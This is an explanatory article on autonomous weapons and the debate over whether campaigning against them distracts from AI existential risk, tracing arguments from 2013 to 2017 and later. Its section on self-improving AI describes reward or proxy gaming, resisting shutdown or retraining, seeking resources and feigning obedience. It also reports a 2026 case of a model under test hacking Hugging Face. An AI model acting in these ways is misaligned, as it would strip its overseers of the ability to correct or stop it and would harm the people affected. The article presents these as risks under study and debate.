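# Lethal autonomous weapons and the debate over whether they distract from AI existential risk

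## What the two dangers are, and what it means to say that one distracts from the other

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and campaigners call them killer robots. Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the separate risk that AI systems able to improve themselves will escape human control and cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Since about 2013, people who worry about AI have disagreed over how work on one of these dangers affects work on the other. Some think that campaigning against autonomous weapons takes attention, money or goodwill away from existential risk, which they consider the larger danger. Others think it gives governments practice they will need for dealing with that risk. Still others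 think that talk of extinction distracts from weapons that already exist.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once someone switches it on, attacks in response to what its sensors detect. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, the sensors register heat, light, movement, shape, weight or a radar signal. The weapon attacks when the reading fits a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where. An autonomous weapon does not need AI. A landmine's target profile is the pressure of a foot or a wheel, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

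The US military uses a similar test. Its definition, which the United States repeated in a submission to the United Nations, covers a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That includes systems whose operators watch and can step in. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that US policy sorts weapons by the operator's role: a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", a supervised one has a human "on the loop" who can halt an attack, and a fully autonomous one has the human "out of the loop".

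States have been working on their own characterization of these weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their expert group's December 2025 draft, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group's chair explained the final wording in a September 2026 session, for which the UN has published an automatic transcript. The test is what a system can do, and the group declined to adopt proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A weapon with an autonomous mode therefore counts even if its makers designed it mainly for something else. The chair also addressed the objection that a human always chooses the target in some sense. Attackers who have identified a particular enemy formation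 have determined the group of targets themselves, but if they have only set a class of target and the weapon picks within it, the weapon still falls under the characterization.

Remotely flown drones and decision-support systems are often confused with autonomous weapons. The pilot of a remotely flown drone may make every decision about targets and force, as the Turkish broadcaster A News pointed out in an explainer on the November 2026 treaty conference. Navigating by itself or locking on to a target that a person has already chosen does not make a drone an autonomous weapon. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a human still orders the attack. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) gives as examples Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army has used to identify alleged targets in Gaza,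 and warns against confusing them with weapons that carry out attacks by themselves.

The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support is less clear in practice than in definition. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists over-reliance on the software's output among the risks of decision support. An officer who approves every recommendation without checking it exercises little control, but the system is still defined as decision support. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore leave such practices unregulated.

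Autonomous weapons also differ in what they attack, and much of the later argument depends on which kind a writer has in mind. Aguirre (2020) sorted them by target in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI is a non-profit that campaigns on both autonomous weapons and superintelligence.

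- Anti-personnel weapons attack people. The anti-personnel landmine is the oldest example in wide use, although Aguirre's own category would leave it out, since he considers only weapons that contain some form of AI.
- Other weapons attack crewed vehicles and installations. Sensor-fused munitions, which search an area for the signature of a vehicle and fire at it, already do this. Aguirre finds them less worrying because their targets are more likely to be legitimate military ones.
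- A further class attacks other machines. Automated anti-missile guns on warships are the standard case, and Aguirre knew of nobody who wanted to prohibit them. He did see a danger in very effective defences against ballistic missiles, which could upset nuclear deterrence.

The classes can overlap, since an army might use a small, cheap drone built for one kind of target against another. According to the ICRC, militaries now mostly aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present, and nearly always with a human supervisor who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. In an earlier edition of the paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC also listed the trends that could weaken these limits: swarms, AI in targeting, a wider range of targets, and "offensive" systems such as loitering munitions, which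 circle over an area before they strike. FLI's campaign concentrates on lethal anti-personnel weapons, so a ship's missile defence is a poor illustration of the campaign's concerns and a weak counterexample to them.

### Loss of control over self-improving AI

A catastrophic risk threatens death or damage on a global scale that humanity would survive, while an existential risk threatens something humanity could not recover from. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives extinction as the obvious case of an existential risk and a permanent dystopia as another. A weapon that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if it also made recovery impossible.

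The argument that AI poses an existential risk starts with the automation of AI research. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation helps build a more capable successor, which may do that work faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It could lead past artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, to superintelligence, which far surpasses human abilities.

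Human oversight cannot speed up in a comparable way. People check a system by reading its work, testing it and comparing the result with what they would have done. These checks weaken once the system produces more than people can read and surpasses their expertise in the subject.

This would matter less if the system pursued the goals its developers intended. Getting it to do so is the problem of alignment, and developers have no sure way to solve it. In training they reward behaviour they can measure, and the system may learn to score well on the measure at the expense of the goal it stood for. Hendrycks and colleagues call this proxy gaming. They add that a system's goals may drift as it adapts to new circumstances.

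A capable system with the wrong goal can have a practical reason to resist being switched off or retrained, because either would stop it from reaching that goal. It may also have reason to acquire money, computing power and influence, which help with many goals, and to appear obedient in the meantime. If it succeeds, people lose control of it, meaning they can no longer correct, stop or replace it. Human extinction or permanent disempowerment might follow because human needs conflict with the system's goal.

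No one in this account intends harm. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore separate "rogue AIs" from malicious use and classify the cause as internal to the technology. They discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere, as part of the competitive pressure that pushes armies to deploy unsafe systems and hand over decisions. The danger does not depend on weapons either. A system with access to computer networks could break into other machines, obtain money, deceive people and interfere with the services they depend on. Armed machines might make its task easier, but a ban on them would not affect a system in a data centre.

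In 2026 an AI model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, a small real case of unarmed AI doing unauthorised harm. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* cites the incident as a sign of growing autonomy. A break-in is far from a permanent loss of control, so the incident supports the early steps of the argument more than the last. CBS News also quotes people who differ widely about the argument as a whole. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, puts the chance of losing control within a few decades well above 50 percent if an unrestrained race continues. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute considers today's systems nowhere near general human ability. The percentages are personal judgements about different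 events and periods, so averaging them would not give a usable estimate. Such judgements still matter to the debate about distraction, because anyone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely has little reason to mind if weapons take attention away from it.

### The distraction claim

The distraction claim is that effort spent on one AI danger reduces useful effort on a more important one. Aguirre wrote in 2020 that he had never seen the case against weapons work made in detail or in writing, but had a strong impression of scepticism within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many early funders of AI safety belong to it. When people make an argument mostly in conversation, they tend to be vague about which resource is scarce. Here it could be public attention, money and skilled people, or political goodwill.

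Whichever resource is meant, the distraction claim holds only if three things are true. The supply of that resource must be roughly fixed. One cause must take some of what would otherwise have gone to the other. And the work it displaces must have been worth more than the work that replaces it.

An invented example shows how these conditions interact. A donor gives all of their money, 100 units, to research on keeping AI under control. Each unit does 3 points of good when spent on that research and 1 point when spent on a campaign against autonomous weapons. The donor then becomes interested in the campaign and gives it 30 units.

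| What the donor does | Total budget | Research | Campaign | Good done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds research only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| Moves 30 units from research | 100 | 70 | 30 | 240 |
| Adds 10 new units and moves 20 | 110 | 80 | 30 | 270 |
| Adds 30 new units | 130 | 100 | 30 | 330 |

If the budget is fixed, the campaign causes a loss of 60 points, and the charge of distraction is correct. If the budget instead grows by the full 30 units, research loses nothing and the charge is false. In practice, the budget probably grows by less than that, so the campaign still takes some resources from research.

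Suppose the campaign receives *x* units, *d* of which would otherwise have gone to research, and each unit does *w* points of good in the campaign and *r* in research. The net effect is *wx* − *rd*, so the campaign distracts when *d*/*x* is greater than *w*/*r*. With the figures above, that happens when more than a third of the campaign's money comes out of research. If the donor had split the budget between research and an opera house, and took the 30 units from the opera, *d* would be zero and research would lose nothing, even though the budget was fixed. And if a unit of campaigning did 4 points of good, moving 30 units out of research would leave research with less money but raise the total good from 300 to 330.

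Growth can also mislead, because the 30 new units count in the campaign's favour only if the campaign brought them in. If the donor would have added them anyway and given them to research, the right comparison would be with 390 points, and the campaign would have caused a loss of 60 points. Settling a real case requires knowing what people would otherwise have done, which accounts and budgets do not record.

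Money and skilled people fit the example best. Aguirre heard this version of the argument as the complaint that weapons are "somebody else's problem" and that effort would achieve more elsewhere. A foundation's grants for a given year are close to fixed, and a machine-learning researcher who spends a month on a weapons treaty loses a month of research. But a disarmament lawyer was unlikely to work on alignment anyway. One critic who commented on Aguirre's essay wanted advocacy on autonomous weapons compared with advocacy on hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyberweapons. People who already work in arms control would more realistically switch to those issues than to AI safety, so their work on autonomous weapons seems to take little away from AI safety.

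Public attention is harder to measure. A newspaper's front page has fixed space and a parliamentary committee has fixed time, but a person can start to worry about one thing and still worry about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, makes a similar distinction. It treats one experiment on the effects of existential-risk stories as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

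Political goodwill is the resource least like money, because using it for one cause does not always leave less for another. Aguirre had heard the argument that campaigning against autonomous weapons antagonises the US military and government, and so reduces campaigners' influence on other matters. He called it misguided, partly because he thinks limits on these weapons serve American security, and partly because neither the government nor the military is a single body. The second reason matters because an official annoyed by a weapons campaign may have no say over AI laboratories. It fails where one office handles both subjects, and Aguirre offered no evidence of how officials had reacted. Working together can also build goodwill, since officials who have worked with a campaigner on one treaty may listen more readily on the next subject.

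A fourth version of the claim is that images of armed robots confuse people about the risk from superintelligence. If "dangerous AI" makes people picture an armed robot, they may conclude that the danger lies in the gun, or that it disappears as long as nobody arms the machine. They would then misunderstand the risk however much time and money they gave it, so this version doesn't depend on either being scarce. One could test it by checking what people believe, and which remedies they support, after seeing such images.

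The two vocabularies overlap. Tegmark spoke to CBS News of "billions of superintelligent robots" when warning about superintelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other organisations, quotes a campaigner for a weapons treaty on the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons. Such phrases show only that the two dangers would be easy to confuse. The overview on anthropomorphism suggests that human-like framing may make speculative AI agents vivid, but says that its causal role still needs study. The image of the robot soldier may also do the weapons campaign some harm, by making a present problem of mines, missiles and loitering munitions look like science fiction.

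People make the distraction charge in both directions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the opposite charge, that hypothetical future catastrophes divert attention and resources from the harms of present AI systems. The same three conditions apply with the causes swapped. In the example, a donor who moved 30 units from the campaign to research would do more good if research were worth 3 points a unit and the campaign 1, and less good if the values were reversed. Two people who agree on where every unit went can therefore still accuse each other of distraction, because they disagree about what the work is worth.

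## 2012 to 2017: two campaigns meet, and the first complaints of distraction

The campaign against autonomous weapons and the concern about superintelligence began among different people for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took up both in 2015. By then, a member of a web forum had complained that people who worried about AI had more important things to do than discuss armed drones.

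### The campaign against killer robots

The idea of a ban came from academics who studied military robots. In *Mission Statement*, Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2009) set out the aims of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which the four of them had founded in Sheffield. They asked governments to discuss whether military robots would make it easier to start a war, and whether to limit the robots' range and weapons. They also proposed prohibiting armed autonomous systems, because machines "should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

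In November, Human Rights Watch (2012) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* argued that these weapons could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, or judge whether the harm to civilians outweighed the military advantage of an attack. It also argued that an autocrat could turn robots on his own people because they would feel no compassion for their victims, and that courts would struggle to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer responsible for unlawful killings. Human Rights Watch believed such weapons did not yet exist, though many experts expected them in 20 to 30 years, and it wanted governments to ban them before armies had invested too much to give them up.

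Two days after the report came out, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) read it as a moratorium of up to ten years on lethal autonomous systems, though senior officials could waive it. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. Several members had helped win the bans on anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing called for national moratoria in May, and in November the 117 member states of the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts in 2014.

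This case does not depend on machines being smarter than people. Human Rights Watch warned of a "robotic arms race", in which one country's deployment would push others to give up restraint, and people who worry about superintelligence have a similar fear about AI laboratories. But the campaign's staff and supporters came mostly from disarmament and human rights, so it probably drew very little on AI safety research in its early years.

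### The concern about superintelligence

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and other pioneers of computing had warned long before that machines might escape human control. By 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, was working on the problem. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a much wider public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

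Bostrom did not claim that such a machine was close. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell stressed this in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, their 2016 reply in MIT Technology Review to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent had chosen "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell replied that a distant danger can still deserve early work. They pointed to Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

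Campaigners expected autonomous weapons soon, while most researchers expected superintelligence after 2040, if at all. Someone would therefore start with weapons if they ranked the dangers by how soon they would arrive, but with superintelligence if they ranked them by what humanity stood to lose.

### The 2013 argument over the term "AI risk"

The two subjects came together in 2013 on LessWrong, a forum founded by Yudkowsky and used by many people interested in MIRI's work. The novelist Daniel Suarez had given a talk arguing that drones able to kill without a human decision threaten democracy, because they let a few people hold great power. A member posted about the talk under the title *Near-Term Risk*, adding that no organisation seemed to be working on the problem and that MIRI dealt only with AGI. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had launched that April, so the remark shows how little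 the two circles knew of each other.

In an early reply, one commenter made a recognisable distraction claim, asking why the forum should form opinions on military law, a subject on which nobody there had expertise or influence. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was right to spend a day on questions close to his life's work, and was happy to chat about killer robots, but only for the same reason as chatting about time travel in fan fiction. In the same reply, the commenter argued that people who take up one unusual cause are more persuasive than people who take up several, and that predictions of doom can discredit a cause.

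The post's author replied that spreading the word had taken 1/4,204,800 of a lifetime, which is ten minutes in an eighty-year life. This answers the complaint about time well, since ten minutes displace almost nothing. It doesn't address credibility, because a reputation for doom-mongering doesn't depend on how long the post took to write.

Other commenters objected to the vocabulary. One thought that calling armed drones an "AI risk" was a slight abuse of the term, which in those circles meant danger from AI smarter than people. In this commenter's view, the problem was that someone had given the drones too much power, not that they were too clever, and even a stupid program is dangerous when it controls nuclear warheads. A second commenter suggested writing "(weak) AI risk" to prevent confusion. The post's author had already removed the phrase so that readers would not dismiss the message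 because of it.

The distinction is useful because the two dangers have different remedies. Disconnecting the stupid program from the warheads ends the danger, but a superintelligence would be dangerous even if it weren't connected to any weapons.

But power and intelligence are harder to separate than the objection suggests. Armies delegate decisions to machines because the machines have become good at making them, so more intelligent machines are given more power. Delegation is also part of the existential case, since Dafoe and Russell located the danger in *deploying*, perhaps irreversibly, a system more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, and deploying a system means letting it act. One LessWrong commenter concluded that it hardly matters whether an unfriendly AI gets its power by being handed a gun or by outsmarting us. That may be true for the victims, but anyone trying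 to prevent the outcome needs to know which is happening.

The post's author rejected both descriptions. In Suarez's argument, the danger came from the people who command the drones, and making the drones smarter or dumber would not remove it.

Two different kinds of danger can also affect each other. In the same thread, a commenter feared that if one major power built large numbers of autonomous drones, the others would too, and that this arms race could eventually lead to unfriendly AI. If that is right, preventing the race would reduce the danger from superintelligence.

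Yudkowsky treated the subject as a military problem. In a comment that others in the thread attribute to him, he wrote that "when killer robots are outlawed, only rogue nations will have massive drone armies". He objected that a ban would disarm the wrong side, and did not complain that the subject took attention away from AGI. He hoped that drones built to destroy other drones would have the advantage, but doubted they would, because an attacker could build machines to destroy them in turn. Another commenter replied that a few outlaw states with autonomous drones would still be no match for major powers with semi-autonomous ones.

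### The two letters of 2015

FLI, which the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre had founded with others in 2014, published an open letter in January 2015 after a conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories, who included Bostrom, Russell, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, called for more research to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want. They did not call for any bans. An accompanying list of research questions included whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war and whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban.

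FLI took a position in July with a second letter, presented at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its signatories concluded that a military AI arms race was a bad idea and that governments should prevent it with "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They expected such weapons within "years, not decades" and predicted that they would become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow, cheap enough for terrorists and warlords. They also worried that AI weapons might turn the public against AI in general, and compared their position to that of chemists and biologists, who have an interest in keeping their fields apart from chemical and biological weapons.

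Hawking, Musk and Russell signed this letter too. More than 3,700 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed, along with more than 20,000 other people.

One way to look for distraction is to check funding for AI safety at the time. In January 2015, just after the first letter, Musk gave FLI ten million dollars for research grants, so FLI's safety budget was growing in the year it took up weapons. The gift came six months before the weapons letter, so the campaign did not bring it about, and there is no sign that the campaign reduced it. But an open letter takes mostly staff time and the attention of its signatories, and nobody recorded what FLI's small staff would otherwise have done in those months.

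Attention did sometimes shift away from long-term AI risk. In an essay for *AI Matters*, a newsletter for AI researchers, Rahtz said that unemployment, the long-term risks of AI and autonomous weapons stood out to him. He had been interested in AI risk research for a while but no longer thought it was the pressing issue. He is only one case, and because he reached that view after months of reading, it is hard to call him distracted.

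Some critics of the second letter thought it asked the wrong people to disarm. University of Oxford's *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* agrees that the world would be better without these weapons, but points out that the letter's audience was overwhelmingly Western. It argues that until a universal ban takes hold, a country cannot be wrong to prepare for war. This argument, which resembles Yudkowsky's 2013 objection, counts more against voluntary restraint by Western laboratories than against a treaty that binds every side.

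### Did the signatories really fear sentient robots?

Two days after the weapons letter appeared, the robotics researcher Jai Galliott, who had once supported the campaign, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). He suggested that its supporters had confused the two subjects, and wrote that many of the 12,000 people who had signed by then were really worried about "the development of sentient robots", not about machines that select and attack targets. He thought sentient robots would never exist, and mentioned the belief that a soul cannot be copied and an argument that some brain processes are not computations, so no computer can reproduce them. If thinking robots are impossible, he concluded, the case for a total ban is shaky. Another of his articles, *Killer robots maybe not be such bad news in modern warfare*,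 also warned that Hollywood fears of a "robopocalypse" could hold back technology that saves lives.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had helped publish the letter, answered him in The Conversation. Walsh wrote that the letter does not discuss sentient weapons, and that the case for a ban is the same whether or not robots ever become sentient. He argued that even stupid AI in a killer robot would be very bad, and gave the example of a swarm of armed quadcopters built from parts practically on the shelves of hardware stores.

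They also argued about whether the weapons already existed. Galliott pointed to the automatic guns that the Australian navy uses to shoot down incoming missiles, to which nobody seemed to object. Walsh replied that the letter covered only offensive weapons. He gave the example of a sentry gun on the Korean border, which he said could identify and kill people up to four kilometres away in automatic mode. Galliott thought UN bans were virtually useless. Walsh countered by citing the destruction of 46 million landmines and the absence of blinding lasers from battlefields at the time.

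Walsh was right about the text of the letter, but Galliott's claim was about what the signatories had in mind, and neither man had asked them. At least one signatory had been thinking well beyond quadcopters. In Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, the journalist George Dvorsky described a future in which rival military AIs, more intelligent than humans, fight each other too fast for people to understand or control. He wrote that this was exactly the arms race that the signatories, himself included, wanted to avoid. So Galliott was partly right, at least in this case, although Dvorsky feared superior intelligence rather than sentience.

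People who worried about superintelligence rejected the sentience story as well. Dafoe and Russell complained that the media misrepresented the danger as "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark listed the fear of robots as a common myth about AI, because a misaligned intelligence needs only an internet connection, not a body. Tegmark, FLI's best-known spokesman, was thus telling readers that robots were not the main worry while FLI campaigned against armed ones. The positions are compatible, but a newspaper reader could easily miss that, and *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny killer drones that FLI released in November 2017, did not make it clearer.

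### Bogosian's case against campaigning

In August 2017 Musk and more than 100 other experts asked the UN to ban autonomous weapons. Bogosian replied in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that effective altruists should put no effort into seeking a ban. He had served in a field artillery unit and disclosed that he was starting work on a research proposal for the Army Research Office.

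The post is close to the written case that Aguirre said in 2020 he had never seen, but Bogosian wrote very little in it about scarce resources. He did not know whether any effective altruist had worked on a ban, though he had seen FLI make a "nontrivial effort", and he did not estimate how much that effort took away from other causes. He argued that the work had zero or negative value. If so, every hour spent on it is a loss, whether that hour would otherwise have gone to AI safety research or been someone's free time.

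He first addressed the view that being killed by a machine is morally worse than being killed by a soldier. Most soldiers, he wrote, do not deliberate about each death. They fire on a position and follow memorised rules of engagement, which he compared to an algorithm. In an artillery strike, an officer requests fire, an observer passes on the coordinates, a fire direction centre checks them against the positions of civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires. Nobody in the chain deliberates about whether the killing is right. When a strike goes wrong, the commander whose procedures were faulty is often blamed, and the engineer who programmed an autonomous weapon could be blamed in the same way.

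This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that soldiers reason carefully about morality. It is weaker against Human Rights Watch, whose complaint was partly legal, because convicting an engineer for a death in a war he or she never saw is much harder than assigning blame. Bogosian admitted that he skipped most of the philosophical literature because his readers mainly judged actions by their consequences.

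Much of the post therefore deals with consequences. He used a simple model of war deaths to argue that robots might save lives overall. His most important argument for existential risk addressed the fear that autonomous weapons would start a race to build AI and so make it less safe. He argued that countries and companies would race to build AGI even if nobody armed it, because it would be useful almost everywhere and military power rests on economic power, so restricting one or two uses would change little. He added that armies were behind universities and technology companies in AI.

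Later figures support him on scale. The Belfer Center at Harvard cites an estimate that world military spending on AI was $9.2 billion in 2023. Civilian investment was several times larger. But by the same estimate, military spending doubled in a single year, and armies can also affect a race in ways other than spending. A government that regards AI as a weapon has a reason to shield its laboratories from any rule that would slow them, even if the army pays for none of their research.

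Bogosian added that faster AI development could be good, because AI would help with other dangers and bring a better future sooner. Lee Sharkey, a commenter whose main objection was that governments could use autonomous weapons to crush dissent, answered that in the long run this holds only if someone has already solved AI safety. Bogosian replied that one cannot assume AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and that he was unsure whether faster development was better overall. Their disagreement came down, as it often does, to how likely each of them thought the catastrophe was.

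He also doubted that arms control could work. In his view, it seemed to succeed only with weapons that countries do not really need, so activism would fail if AI weapons were vital to national security. If he was right, the same reasoning would cast doubt on any treaty to restrain AGI, which governments might consider far more vital than drones.

### Would a superintelligence need the weapons?

Another worry was that a hostile AI might take over autonomous weapons and use them. Bogosian answered that removing autonomous weapons would not stop a superintelligence, which could manipulate people, hack other systems, design biological weapons or build its own robots. One scenario in Bostrom's book supports his argument, because the superintelligence in it manufactures its weapons in secret and doesn't need an existing army.

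The argument is convincing for a system that can do all of those things, but less so for a dangerous system with much more limited abilities, to which a ready-made arsenal could make a large difference. One commenter suggested that military AI might become catastrophically dangerous before superintelligence exists. According to LSE's *Why artificial intelligence weapons are so scary* (2015), the engineer Zach Musgrave and the philosopher Bryan Roberts considered human hackers the immediate danger, because they could so easily corrupt AI weapons and turn them into "indiscriminate death machines".

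Bogosian thought that a machine able to replace a soldier would be as suspicious of strange orders as a soldier is. But that assumes the machine would have general intelligence, good judgement and the right values, which alignment researchers were still trying to achieve. Another commenter pointed out that many narrow machines might together replace an army even if none of them had general intelligence. Bogosian replied that narrow machines might be easier to give ethical guidance to. On the risk of weapons already in service being hacked, he noted that fighter jets and power stations can be hacked too, and that the military protects its equipment better than civilians do.

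### Flash crashes and secrecy

Bogosian had written that armies would replace soldiers only with machines that were at least as good at avoiding errors. A commenter objected that a machine can make fewer small errors and still make a huge one, and gave the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9 percent in five minutes, and unexpected behaviour by trading algorithms made the fall worse. Prices soon recovered. The commenter imagined a military equivalent, a war between the United States and China that starts by mistake and stops just as suddenly, with 100 million people dead.

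A low average error rate does not settle the matter if the errors happen together. Suppose that 1,000 human sentries each misread a border incident 1 percent of the time, independently of one another. On average, ten of them fire wrongly in each incident, and there is almost no chance that all 1,000 do. If they are replaced with 1,000 copies of a program that misreads only 0.1 percent of incidents, the average falls to one wrongful shot per incident. But the copies all misread the same incidents, so about once in every thousand incidents, all 1,000 fire wrongly.

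Bogosian replied that humans also make terrible mistakes, and that a war on that scale would require machines in command of whole theatres, which he said would not happen soon. He expected automation to be slow because destroyer crews had shrunk only from 350 to 250 in the seventy years since the Second World War. The commenter answered that people have common sense in unfamiliar situations, and that competition had already led firms to automate much of finance. Bogosian was right that errors by a few autonomous sentries would not be enough to cause 100 million deaths, but they could start a border clash that people then escalated.

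The commenter proposed requiring human approval for every kill, which would preserve nearly all the advantages of the weapons. Bogosian doubted that anyone could draw such a line. He asked whether a person would have to approve each shot, or whether a commander could give a general order to fire, as commanders do now. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law later warned that human approval may only delay escalation if there is no way to halt it on all sides. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, also later described "flash wars" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, and argued that armies may give up human control because the slower side fears losing.

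Another commenter raised the link to AGI that Bogosian had left out, arguing that the more important AI becomes to militaries, the harder it is for states to share information about it and coordinate its development, which could be bad for safety. Bogosian agreed that military AI would be secret but said the rest of AI would not be. He wrote that navies keep their warship designs secret without making cruise liners any less safe.

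The comparison works only as long as the two kinds of design stay separate. A warship's secrets have little to do with passenger safety, but the same AI model might be used to write software for a bank and plan attacks for an army.

He also cited a model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which secrecy makes the outcome safer. In their model, each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong incentive to drop its precautions, and the leader can then take only as many as its lead allows. Teams that know less about each other have less reason to cut precautions so far. But Armstrong and his co-authors also found that hostility between the teams raises the danger, and a contest over weapons could well make rivals more hostile. Their result also concerns knowledge of who is ahead, so it does not show any benefit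 in hiding a safety technique that everyone could use.

### The army as a testing ground

Bogosian ended by arguing that military AI should be welcomed because no machines would face stricter demands for safety, reliability and ethics than those built to kill people, which ethics panels and international watchdogs would scrutinize. He said researchers should help test these systems and then apply the resulting standards to AI in general. The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots, they should engage them* (2015) had similarly recommended experiments with military robots two years earlier, so that policy could be based on hard data.

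A 2019 report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives some reason to doubt that armies work this way. Bruce Jette, then the US Army's head of acquisitions, described a system that would classify threats, choose targets and fire artillery without human involvement. Once it existed, he said, the army could add an interface to deal with any "safety concerns". He was describing safety as something to add at the end, whereas Bogosian expected it to guide the design, though one official's remark at a conference does not show how a whole army works.

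Secrecy is a bigger difficulty. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, predicts that most such systems will remain highly classified, making them hard for outsiders to evaluate. Bogosian had said much the same in his answer about cruise liners. If military AI is secret, the civilian researchers who were supposed to learn from its testing will see very little of that testing.

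## 2017 to 2022: could autonomous weapons themselves cause a global catastrophe?

In 2017, Kyle Bogosian argued that campaigning against autonomous weapons did little or no good. He would be wrong if the weapons themselves could cause a global catastrophe, because the campaign would then be work on catastrophic risk. Over the next few years, FLI and its allies argued that the weapons could cause one, either by killing enormous numbers of people directly or by starting a war that turned nuclear.

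If autonomous weapons could themselves cause a global catastrophe, the campaign against them could no longer be seen as a side issue, though someone who thinks superintelligence could end humanity might still prefer to spend the time on alignment.

### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

In November 2017 Stuart Russell presented FLI's short film *Slaughterbots* during the CCW talks in Geneva. In the film, the head of an arms company shows off a tiny drone that finds a chosen person and kills them with an explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones against the US Congress and university students. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists and that time to act is running out (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*).

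Russell later explained his reasons in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Campaigners had worried that robots would accidentally hit civilians, for example by mistaking a child's toy gun for a real one. Russell came to see this emphasis as a strategic mistake, since it drew attention away from how the weapons would change war. He also doubted that moral arguments would move the governments that mattered, and wanted to appeal to their self-interest, since no government would want its enemies to have a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

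Russell also wanted to replace the images used in news stories about autonomous weapons. These were usually of the robots from the *Terminator* films, which led people to think that the weapons were science fiction and that the problem was a conscious machine that hated humans. Russell wrote that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually replaced them. If he was right, the film made the two dangers a little harder to confuse, because it showed a tiny drone that obeys its owner rather than a rebellious superintelligence. But this was his impression, and he did not measure what viewers believed. Many of his AI colleagues mistook the film's sales pitch for a real one, while the Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

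The film's argument depends on scale. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) had already identified scalability, rather than superiority in combat, as the main strategic effect of autonomous weapons. If drones choose their own targets, a few people could launch as many as they can buy, whereas a thousand rifles need a thousand soldiers and a thousand remotely flown drones need many pilots.

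Paul Scharre, who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, published a rebuttal in December. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions that he rejected:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
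- Nobody has an effective defence against them.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

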